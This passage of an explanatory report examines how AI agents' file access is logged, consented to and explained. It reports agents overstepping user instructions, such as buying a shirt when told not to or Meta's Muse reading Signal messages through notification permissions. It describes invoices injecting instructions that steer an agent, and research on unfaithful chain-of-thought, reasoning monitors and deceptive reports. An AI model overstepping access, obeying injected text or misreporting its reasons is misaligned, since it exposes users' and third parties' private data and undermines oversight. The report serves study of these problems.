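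*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) illustrates the problem with a purchase. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. The retailer accepted a valid token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction never left the provider's system.

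In Luitel's remedy, the agent's provider first signs a record linking the user's account, the agent and the specific task. The provider turns the user's request into limits that other systems can check, and the user approves them. Every subsequent request then includes a random task reference, which each company records. The retailer checks the limits before it completes the sale, and each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

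This scheme would be harder to apply to the expense request. A shop can check a rule like "do not buy", but a storage service can't check "read only what the expenses require", because nobody knows beforehand which files those are. The task reference would still connect the 41 reads and the calendar lookup to one request, even if no service could judge whether each step was within bounds. But any shared label reduces privacy by letting companies link a person's activity, so Luitel wants the reference to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved.

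Some of this record-keeping exists for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of the limits a user approved and the information each participant received. Shops and payment services have money at stake in a dispute, so they have a motive to keep records that match. No company loses a sale or owes a refund when an assistant reads a private letter, so companies face less pressure to build the equivalent for file access.

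The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address part of the problem. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST to identify protocols or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. But Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking one company's records to the next company's.

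### Separate accounts for agents

Within a single organisation, the obvious fix is to stop agents from using people's accounts. Microsoft distinguishes three ways for an agent to get access: on behalf of a user, as an application, or with its own user identity. An agent with its own identity has an account that Microsoft marks as "agentic" in the company directory. The account has its own user ID, mailbox and storage but no password, and is permanently linked to the agent instance that created it.

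These accounts belong to Entra, Microsoft's service for managing identities. Microsoft made its Entra Agent ID platform generally available in April 2026, according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Petri's *Microsoft Entra Gets New Logging Tools for Agent and Service Monitoring* reports that administrators can now filter sign-in records with an "is Agent" setting. This helps show who signed in, but a sign-in record doesn't list the files the agent opened afterwards.

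Giving an agent a separate account creates two problems. Microsoft describes the account's access as "persistent, accumulative", so an agent that colleagues keep adding to folders may eventually be able to read more than any one of them intended. And if the log names only an expense assistant that serves 50 people, it no longer shows whose expenses the assistant was totalling.

### Tokens that name both

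A token can carry both identities. OAuth is the standard that lets an application use an online account without the user's password, by giving it an access token. An extension to it, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020, describes how an agent can trade tokens for a new one that names the user and the agent together. The agent sends the authorisation server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent. If the server's policy lets this agent act for this user, it issues a token for the drive, which might contain:

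```json
{
  "iss": "employer-login-service",
  "aud": "cloud-drive",
  "sub": "user-1047",
  "act": { "sub": "expense-assistant" },
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1793700300
}
```

The first two fields give the service that issued the token and the service that should accept it. "Sub", for subject, is the user, and "act", for actor, is the agent. "Scope" is what the token permits, and "exp" is when it expires, here 10:05 UTC on November 3, 2026. If the drive logs both "sub" and "act", an investigator can see that the expense assistant opened the letter on behalf of user 1047.

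RFC 8693 also allows a token without the actor field. It calls this impersonation, because the drive then cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Adopting token exchange therefore does not guarantee better attribution.

When the assistant passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes the current actor, and its entry can include the assistant as an earlier actor. This preserves the delegation chain, from the person who gave the order to the program that carried out the operation. Under the standard, earlier actors are information only, so the drive has to base its access decision on the user and the current actor.

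The names can also be wrong if someone steals the token. An ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who holds it, as NIST notes, so a thief who copied the expense assistant's token would appear in the log as the expense assistant. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an OAuth extension, reduces this risk by tying a token to a secret key.

### What companies and NIST did in 2026

Some logs now name both the agent and the person it acted for. Red Canary, a security company, describes a Microsoft log event from May 2026 that records an identified agent sending an email on behalf of a named user. Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems, and when one of its own agents acts for a person, the log puts the agent in the user field and the person in a separate "delegator" field. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* cautions that searching only the user field for a person's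 ID will miss everything agents did for them.

Datadog also publishes a table of its coverage, which has gaps. The log identifies the agent when someone uses the full page of Datadog's chat assistant, but not yet when they use the small chat panel. It also doesn't yet cover agents that customers build with Datadog's own tool. Actions by other companies' agents look like any other use of an access key unless they come through Datadog's MCP server. Investigators probably know least about the assistants that users bring from outside, which are also the most likely to go unnamed in the log.

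Microsoft's approach is still mixed. 365 Community's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ* says that Agent 365, a console for overseeing a company's agents, launched with agents that exchange a user's token to act as the user. In April a customer asked in *OBO Agents vs. Execute-as-User Agents* (Dovi, 2026) what the console would offer for agents that simply run under a user's credentials and may never receive their own identity. Large organisations will probably have both kinds for years, and the meaning of a log entry will depend on which kind wrote it.

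NIST is still deciding what to recommend. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would let access systems distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a specific user, and track where prompts and input data came from. The trade groups whose comments Kotz summarises asked for records with a "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution".

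The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the responses and now takes comments continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) The planned result is a guide with worked examples, so it would not be binding.

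The project will begin with agents inside organisations and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later because, according to Booth and colleagues, an enterprise has more control over its agents and the systems they use. That is sensible for a first project, but it postpones the case of someone who connects a consumer agent to a private mailbox. NIST says work on credentials that would bind such an agent to its user is still in its early phases. It adds that connecting an agent securely will also have to be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords.

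### The same entry from two different causes

Suppose all of this works, and the drive's log shows that the expense assistant opened "Letter 12 June" for user 1047 under a permission to read files. The assistant may have searched for "reimbursement" because the employer's policy used the word, or it may have followed an instruction in a stranger's invoice to look for medical letters. In both cases, the log entry would list the same user, agent, permission and file.

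More precise permissions would help somewhat. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which can limit a token to particular actions or data, and Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the terms of an authorisation along a chain of agents. A token that covered only the travel folder would have prevented the assistant from opening the letter, but also any taxi receipt stored elsewhere. But a permission that covers the whole drive does not show why the agent chose a particular file.

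Booth and colleagues asked for ideas on how agents could verifiably log their "actions and intent". Microsoft's *Audit* describes one of the company's sample agents, which gives the model a tool for writing to the audit log so that it can record its deliberation before it acts. In the case of the stranger's invoice, the invoice would already have steered the model by the time it wrote that entry.

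## Can users consent to access that is decided later?

The user in the expense example did agree to the assistant's access in the spring, when they connected the cloud drive and the calendar and clicked "Allow" for both. This is a standing permission, which a user grants once and which covers later uses that nobody knows about yet. The clinic dated its letter June 12, so it did not exist when the user clicked the button.

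### What the user knew in the spring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. To be informed, the person should at least know who will use the data and for what purposes, and European regulators say they should also know what type of data will be used. Companies don't always need consent, since they can often rely on their contract with the user instead. But even where the law doesn't require consent, someone who lets an agent into their files should know what it will access, who runs it and what the access is for.

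When the user granted the standing permission, they knew least about what the access would be for. They linked the calendar to arrange meetings and had no expense claim in mind. They knew slightly more about what the assistant could access, because "your drive" is at least a definite place, though few people could say what is in theirs. They also saw the name of the assistant and the company behind it. By October, however, the company may have replaced the model under that name, and the assistant may hand part of the job to a sub-agent.

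The campaign group Privacy International explains in *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* that users agree to two things. First, they connect a service, which usually gives the connector full access to it. Second, they allow the chatbot to use particular tools, such as one for reading emails, much as they would grant permissions to a phone app. Most people are tired of consent screens after years of cookie banners, and Privacy International thinks it is "just too tempting" to tick the box that always allows access.

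### Purposes that nobody can list in advance

Privacy law also has a principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation should collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it for incompatible ones. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, argues that agents strain this principle, along with consent and data minimisation.

On consent, New America argues that people used to deal directly with each service that wanted their data, even if they clicked through the terms. Now a single prompt to an agent can start actions in dozens of services that the user neither authorises nor sees. New America also argues that it is nearly impossible to define the purposes of data use beforehand, because agents combine data in whatever way a request needs. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist and later applies for disability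 accommodations. The agent then draws on the earlier request to recommend insurance cover. On data minimisation, New America argues that agents depend on context kept over time and across services, which makes it hard even to identify what they have collected.

The point about purpose seems the strongest. A company could accurately state the purpose as "to help with whatever you ask", but that rules out almost nothing. The point about minimisation is weaker, because the *PrivacyPeek* tests suggested that a capable model can do its work with much less excess reading, so agents may not need everything they read.

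Companies have partly addressed this gap by telling users to monitor their agents. Privacy International quotes guidance from Anthropic that advised people to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly, and similar guidance from OpenAI. In theory, this would make consent continuous, but people use agents so that they can do something else in the meantime.

### A permission for notifications

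A permission can give an AI agent more access than the user expects. The Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She had not connected Signal to Muse and did not recall being asked. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read push notifications, which can contain the text of messages.

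Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it took them from the notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Meta's own tool for connecting apps. Meta called the examples Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

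That reply may well be true, and it shows the weakness of this kind of consent. The permission specified a technical route (notifications), but the employee was thinking about whose messages Muse could read.

Another case, reported by Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, is harder to judge. Aten wrote that Muse had read private chats from the Messages app on his Mac. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports his account that he explicitly declined to connect Messages and later found it enabled in Muse's settings. Meta denies that Muse read anything without his consent. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes trying to read the Messages database from his own Mac app and being unable to without Full Disk Access. Aten had therefore probably granted that access at some point, perhaps without connecting it with his messages. That permission doesn't explain how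 the setting he says he declined came to be on.

### Signal's objection

Signal objects to agents at a more basic level, especially those that Apple, Google and Microsoft build into their operating systems. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between devices, but it has to display them in readable form on the screen, where an agent can read them. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), calls these agents an "existential threat" because an app has to run inside the operating system and cannot set the operating system's terms.

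Whittaker had already called an agent's access to Signal messages "an attack vector" that "really nullifies our reason for being" (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*). In 2026 she discussed a prediction by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by following the family group chat. To do hers, Copilot would need access to her credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, and permission to write to her siblings. She said this would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal (The Next Web, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*).

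In November 2026 Signal began blocking screenshots by default on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the block off. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) reports that Whittaker calls the fix incomplete because agents can still reach content on the device through the file system. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) adds that Signal lacks robust tools against agents, particularly on macOS.

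Part of this objection would apply even if the permission screen were perfect. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the claim that an agent that captures a chat "imperils the privacy of all the participants". Even if the Meta employee agreed to let Muse read her own messages, she couldn't consent on her sister's behalf.

Senders accept the risk that a recipient will show their messages to somebody else, but the recipient has usually decided to show that particular message. An agent that reads the screen by default can read the whole conversation without anyone in it making such a decision. The objection is weaker when a user deliberately points the agent at one chat.

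### General instructions to a human assistant

People also give other people access to their papers on very general terms. An executive gives a new assistant the key to the filing cabinet without listing the folders. A human assistant totalling October's expenses might have opened "Letter 12 June" too, and few people would say the assistant did so without consent.

This is a good reason to think users can consent without seeing a list of files. The law doesn't always require that much precision either. Under the GDPR's recitals, people can consent to broad areas of scientific research when nobody can fully specify the purposes at the time, provided the research meets recognised ethical standards.

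General consent to a human assistant relies on unstated safeguards. Most assistants would recognise a clinic's letterhead, stop reading and put the letter back. They have a reputation and a job to lose, and often a duty of confidence. They also work slowly enough for their employer to notice what they are doing. An AI agent can read 41 files in a minute or so, and the letter's contents stay in its context, which is how the AI assistant came to open the calendar.

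So the comparison supports general permissions for agents that people can trust to behave like a discreet assistant. The tests of overreach suggest that many agents could not be trusted that far, although the better models came closer. New America would close part of that gap by giving agents legal duties of care and loyalty to their users.

### Who picks the file on a Mac

Apple says it wants users to have "full transparency, consent and control" over what apps do with their data (*Controlling app access to files in macOS*). macOS has different rules for files that the user picks and files that a program picks.

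When a user chooses a file in an Open dialog, macOS treats that choice as permission and requires nothing more. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy*, an article on macOS 26.4 from a blog about Macs, a separate system service runs the dialog, and only the user sees the lists of files. Double-clicking a document or dragging it onto an app also counts as permission.

A program that picks a file for itself goes through several checks:

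1. The program asks to list a folder or open a file for reading.
2. If the user has given the app Full Disk Access, macOS allows the request.
3. If not, macOS checks whether the user has allowed the app into that particular location, such as Documents, Desktop or Downloads.
4. If the user hasn't, a dialog asks. A "yes" covers the location from then on, not just the one file.

These controls apply to reading, so an app can save a new file in a protected folder without going through them if the user's ordinary file permissions allow it. Consumer agents, by contrast, tend to ask before they send or buy something, but not before they read.

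An agent chooses its own files, so it normally has to go through macOS's privacy checks, and a single "yes" for the Documents folder covers everything in it. *Why all this privacy protection?* (Eclectic Light Company, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a command tool builds an index of files containing certain keywords. The tool can't rely on the user's intent for each file, so it needs consent. Because it has no windows of its own, macOS asks through the app that started it. A coding agent that runs in Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, is in much the same position. If the user gives Terminal Full Disk Access, every other command tool that runs there gets it too.

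When a user chooses a folder in an Open dialog, the app can still decide later which files in it to open. The Eclectic Light Company tested this with an app that asks the user to choose a folder and then opens a random text file from it. macOS treated the random choice as the user's intent. The system log had no informative entry about the permission, and this kind of access continues even when the privacy settings show it as switched off. So a user who picks Documents as an agent's workspace could be approving access to every file inside it, with less evidence afterwards than a consent dialog would leave.

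### Apple's warning and the new controls

*Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces a notice to developers that Apple published by October 2, 2026. Apple wrote that Full Disk Access "largely sidesteps" its privacy controls so that backup apps can work, but that some developers were using it in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple said that with communication apps, this can also compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with. It expected the risks to grow substantially as AI agents become more capable and autonomous, and promised controls that would require "very explicit user action".

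The notice names no company, but Gruber reads it as a response to Muse and its competitors. He also suggests that people who know the iPhone might agree to more than they realise on a Mac. No iPhone permission lets an outside app read someone's email or encrypted messages, so they click OK to everything and assume that Apple still protects them.

Apple introduced the new controls in November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. In version 27.2, a single switch lets an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). In 27.3, a user can let an app control Mail but not Messages. When an app requests Full Disk Access, the default button is now "Choose Folders", and a user who wants to grant everything has to confirm each type of data separately and then enter a password (Tsai, 2026,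 *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). Users can also make apps ask each time they need access, but existing permissions remain valid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). If a user gave Muse full access in September, it therefore keeps that access unless the user changes the setting.

Apple's Siri AI competes with third-party agents. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, has some sympathy with the complaint that Siri AI has comparable access without the same permission screens. He still thinks the folder choice is an improvement, and that it may persuade people who distrust Meta or OpenAI to try those companies' agents.

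Tsai complained in November that apps had no way to tell macOS which folders they needed. A later test version seems to fix this with a feature called Private Folders, which lets apps request specific sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). Apple advises users who aren't sure which folders to choose to contact the app's developer. That is reasonable advice for a photo editor, but an agent's developer doesn't know either, because the folders it needs depend on what the user asks for next month. These folder controls also don't cover the copy of the clinic's letter on the cloud drive, which the assistant can read through a connector without accessing the Mac's files.

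### Asking 41 times

The assistant could ask before it opens each file. At five seconds per prompt, 41 prompts would take almost three and a half minutes. That delay is tolerable, but the user has to stay at the screen, and five seconds is only long enough to read the name "Letter 12 June", not to learn what the letter is about. If the user spent 30 seconds checking each file instead, the prompts would take more than 20 minutes, and the assistant would save little or no time over adding up the expenses by hand.

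People also stop reading prompts, as research on Android phones showed long before AI agents. Android used to list an app's permissions before a user installed it. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those in an online survey could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 36 people used phones that recorded what apps accessed during a week of normal use. When asked afterwards about particular accesses, 80% said they would have blocked at least one, and overall the participants wanted to block more than a third of them. They had accepted the permissions when they installed the apps, so their acceptance was a poor guide to what they wanted later.

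In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. At that rate, a user would approve about 38 of the 41 files. However, Claude Code's prompts are mostly about running commands and changing files, since by default it can read a project's files without asking.

A high approval rate also doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If nearly all the requests were reasonable, approving nearly all of them was correct. The 93% figure doesn't measure how often people approve something they should have refused, which would be more useful to know.

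Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in can work for a bad edit, but by the time a user notices an unwanted read, the agent has already read the file.

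Even reminders that need no answer can irritate people. The macOS 27.3 test version shows an indicator in the menu bar when one app controls another. Pogorelec quotes a tester who found it "super annoying", especially for apps they had already approved.

### Ways to ask less often

Folder limits require one decision from the user. Microsoft's version is an experimental Windows setting, off by default, that lets agents work in Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures (Komando, 2026, *AI apps want the keys to your computer*). Afterwards the user knows which folders the agent could access, but not which files it opened or why. The limits also work best for people who organize their files. They would protect the clinic's letter only if the user had filed it in a private folder and remembered to exclude that folder.

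Permission for a single task supports consent better because it ties access to a purpose. The user could open the drive to the assistant for the October expenses, and the permission would end with the job. New America proposes a similar approach, in which tags link data to a purpose and a system verifies them at each access. The assistant could then ask one question after its search, such as whether to read the 38 files that contain "reimbursement". Even if the user took 20 seconds to answer, that would be about a tenth of the time that 41 prompts take. The user would also learn the search word and could tell the assistant to skip anything that looked like a letter, but they still wouldn't know that one of the letters was medical. And if they scheduled the expense report to run every month, the task permission would become a standing permission again.

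Automatic checks require few decisions from the user. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for Claude Code, which handles permission prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky. By June, users could also add rules that block an action regardless of the classifier's result (Anthropic's *What's new* (2026)). In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user wanted. Auto mode is probably still better than a person who approves everything, but it leaves users knowing the least. They learn which actions it blocks and can only assume that the rest were fine. It would also do little about the clinic's letter, because it allows file reads without running the classifier, on the grounds that they change nothing.

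A system can also learn a user's preferences from earlier decisions and ask only when it is unsure. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu et al., 2025) describes a model that predicted people's decisions about what an agent could access with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when the model was confident. If the lower figure held for the expense request, the system would get about six of the 41 files wrong. The user would know roughly what preferences they had taught the system, but might not know how it applied them to a particular file.

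A user who had always refused access to medical papers might expect such a system to skip the letter. But the file's name doesn't reveal its contents, so some program would have to read the letter to determine that the assistant shouldn't read it. A small program on the user's own computer could do this and keep the letter out of the model's context, but the user would have to give that program standing permission to read everything.

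## Can the agent say why it opened a file?

A user who finds "Letter 12 June" among the 41 files can ask the assistant why it opened the letter. The answer will probably sound reasonable, but whether it is true depends partly on what the user meant by "why".

### Goal, trigger and cause

The goal is what the access was for. The assistant was looking for taxi and meal receipts so it could total October's travel expenses. The trigger is the input that led to the action, in this case a search result that listed the letter among the files containing "reimbursement". The cause is something without which the access would not have happened, in this case the wording of the employer's expense policy, which calls the claim form a "reimbursement" form. If the policy had said "claim form", the assistant might have searched for "taxi" and never found the letter.

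Other things also fit that definition of a cause. The assistant wouldn't have opened the letter if the user had kept the taxi receipts in the travel folder, if the clinic had written "refund", or if the user had never connected the drive. People usually pick the cause that surprises them or that they can change.

The distinction matters most when something has gone wrong. If a stranger's invoice had steered the assistant towards medical letters, the cause would be different, though the goal and even the trigger could be the same. A faithful explanation has to name what actually caused the action, so "I was looking for your receipts" can be true without being faithful.

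### Reasons written before, alongside and after

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text that developers call "thinking" or a chain of thought. Because this text goes into the context, it can influence the next tool call. Before its search, the assistant might have written that the policy mentions a reimbursement form, so it would look for that word. Such a sentence is valuable because the assistant wrote it before anyone complained about the letter. But a model can leave out things that influenced it and include reasons that made no difference.

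A note attached to a tool call is shorter than the model's reasoning, and the model writes it for the user. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, describes "progress updates" that recent Claude models can write just before a tool call, explaining what they have found and what they are about to do. Because each note belongs to a particular call, it is easier to match to a file than a long passage of reasoning. But the model can skip the note, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls. If the assistant read all 38 search results together, it might leave one note about checking files that mention reimbursement. That note would be accurate but would include nothing specific to the letter.

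An explanation the user requests afterwards has the weakest connection to the event. The model has no separate memory of how it chose the file, so it rereads the conversation and writes an account that fits, much as another reader of the transcript would.

The agent may no longer have its earlier reasoning to reread. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and some other older models, Anthropic's programming interface removes the reasoning from previous turns when the user sends a new message. If the user asks "Why did you open my letter?", the interface would therefore remove the text most likely to contain the answer. Newer Claude models keep this reasoning, though switching models mid-conversation can still remove it, as can software faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about worse responses to three changes, including a caching change that dropped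 earlier reasoning. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by April 20.

A later explanation is still useful for facts the model can find in the conversation, such as which word it searched for, and the user can check those against the trace. Motives are harder to check. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine what it did. The risk is greater in an attack. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a compromised model can invent a justification for a malicious action, so they consider it unsafe to rely on the agent's own explanation.

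### Experiments with planted influences

Researchers can't look up a model's true reason to check the stated one, but they can plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early experiments in which suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt, or reordering the options, changed the models' answers without any matching change in their stated reasoning. Other researchers have inserted mistakes into the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

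In a study published in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models trained to reason at length before answering questions that included a hint about the answer. After confirming that the models had used the hint, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These figures come from a passage quoted in a 2026 Hacker News thread started by Boris Cherny (bcherny) of Anthropic's Claude Code team. Both models are now old, and the study did not involve agents that read files.

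*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a situation closer to an agent's. In each of the 5,000 main test cases, a model gets a question with two defensible sides, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a clue to which side the user prefers. The clue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

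They tested 15 open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and run. A separate model then judged whether each answer followed the user's preference, and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. The share of answers with an unreported influence is

*U* = *F* × (1 − *R*),

where *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *R* is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning admits it in 40% of them, then *U* is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers.

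Across the 15 models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the clue arrived. Every model disclosed doing so less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) to 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B) in *R*, and from 3 to 21 points in *U*. Models were also less likely to disclose following raw material than following a summary.

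Gema and colleagues then tried two instructions. In one, they told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between user and tool clues in seven models, but in four of those mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message. It widened the gap in four other models. The other instruction, that a system would monitor the models' reasoning, did not reliably close the gap either. Developers therefore can't count on a prompt instruction to produce honest explanations.

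The experiment has limits. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so they tested what models report about an answer, not about the choice of a file. The results also depend somewhat on the judge. A second judging model reproduced the main findings but found more admissions in every model tested. Still, the expense policy case resembles the one the models handled worst, because the assistant got the word "reimbursement" from raw text that a tool had returned.

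*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker to examine two links, one from an agent's reasoning to its stated decision and one from that decision to its action. The agents played Texas Hold'em, where a program can calculate a reasonable move for comparison. In one set-up, an agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the odds the pot offered, the rule it was using and its decision.

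The agents nearly always did what they had said they would. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. In one poker hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7%, restated a rule under which it should raise, and decided to call instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang found 218 errors in which Haiku misapplied its own rule, and in 99.5% of them it chose the more cautious move. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, such errors fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

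This suggests that when the expense assistant says "I will now read the files containing 'reimbursement'", it will probably do so, but the reason it gives may be a less reliable guide to why. The evidence comes from poker, though, which is very different from searching a cloud drive, and the pattern varied by model. Misapplied rules accounted for a third of Haiku's interpretable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's.

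Wang also warns people who run such tests that some apparent unfaithfulness may come from the measurement. When a program guessed the decision from the agent's free text instead of reading a labelled line, the apparent mismatch between words and actions rose to 22–26%. Most of that was the program's error, because an agent may mention several possible moves before it settles on one.

### What the reasoning text is still good for

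These results are a reason to read the text carefully rather than ignore it, because what a model writes down can be informative even if it leaves other things out. If the assistant's reasoning mentioned a request for medical letters in an invoice, that would be a strong lead, and the investigator could check by opening the invoice. If the reasoning never mentioned the invoice, that would be only weak evidence that the invoice had no influence, because models in the experiments often failed to mention an influence.

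Programmers in the thread bcherny started describe a similar experience. One uses Claude's reasoning to work out what went wrong before trying again. Another often sees from it that the prompt lacked an instruction. A third runs programs that monitor the reasoning of unsupervised agents and interrupt them whenever the word "pragmatic" appears, because that word tends to precede a poor fix. But a fourth has often seen Claude write "confusing off-track nonsense" and then do the right thing.

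Gema and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helps a monitor, here a second model that estimates how far an answer was tailored to the user's preference. Detection scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. With the reasoning included, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained a little in both cases. Most of what the monitors could detect was therefore already visible in the inputs and the answer. An investigator might learn more from a complete trace of the expense request, with the policy followed by the search, than from the assistant's own commentary.

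An agent that states a concern won't necessarily act on it, either. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for cases where a model acknowledges a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The assistant could write that a letter might be private and open it in the next step.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that organisations increasingly use reasoning text as an audit log, and calls such audits unsound if the text doesn't reflect the model's computation. That is right if the text is the only evidence, but an auditor who also has the tool calls and their results can use the text to decide what to check. According to earlier research summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026), how far to trust the text depends on the model and the task, so the percentages from one experiment don't carry over to a different assistant.

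### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers tell their models to be open about their work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks it to be transparent about its reasoning with the people it works for. Claude's written reasoning may be exploratory, but it should reflect what drives its behaviour. The constitution also says that because Claude works so fast, it may need to take active steps to let people oversee its work.

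OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, says the assistant should keep unintended side effects small and tell the user about significant ones. A model could follow that rule without mentioning that it had read the clinic's letter, since reading it changed nothing.

These documents describe what the developers want, and the models may not comply. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported finding deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, down from 4.8% for its earlier model o3. Deception included claims about actions the model had not taken. OpenAI detected it by having a monitor read the models' reasoning, so the figures could miss a false report if the reasoning gave no sign of it. Newer models have since replaced both, and a test for false claims would not catch an assistant that never mentioned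 the letter.

### When the product hides the reasoning

Most users of commercial agents can't read the full reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Anthropic says that no display setting now returns the raw text, and that newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default. An application's developer can ask for summaries, which a different model writes.

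Anthropic's documentation says that summaries prevent misuse. Several people in the Hacker News thread think the main purpose is to stop competitors from training models on Claude's reasoning. Cherny said Claude Code hides the text because most people don't look at it and because skipping the summary makes responses faster. He said the change affects only the display, not how Claude reasons, and that users can bring the summaries back with a setting.

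Olson's May 2026 Bloomberg piece, *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, mentions the missing text. According to Shopifreaks' summary, *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), some developers at workshops in London said they felt pushed out of the programming process and pointed out that the latest versions of Claude Code no longer displayed text about its chain of thought. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, said the problem was insufficient communication, not missing controls.

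Cherny's post confirms that the developers were right about the default, and Wu was right that a setting existed. But the setting only brings back a summary, and someone who didn't know about it would not have had even that summary when they needed it.

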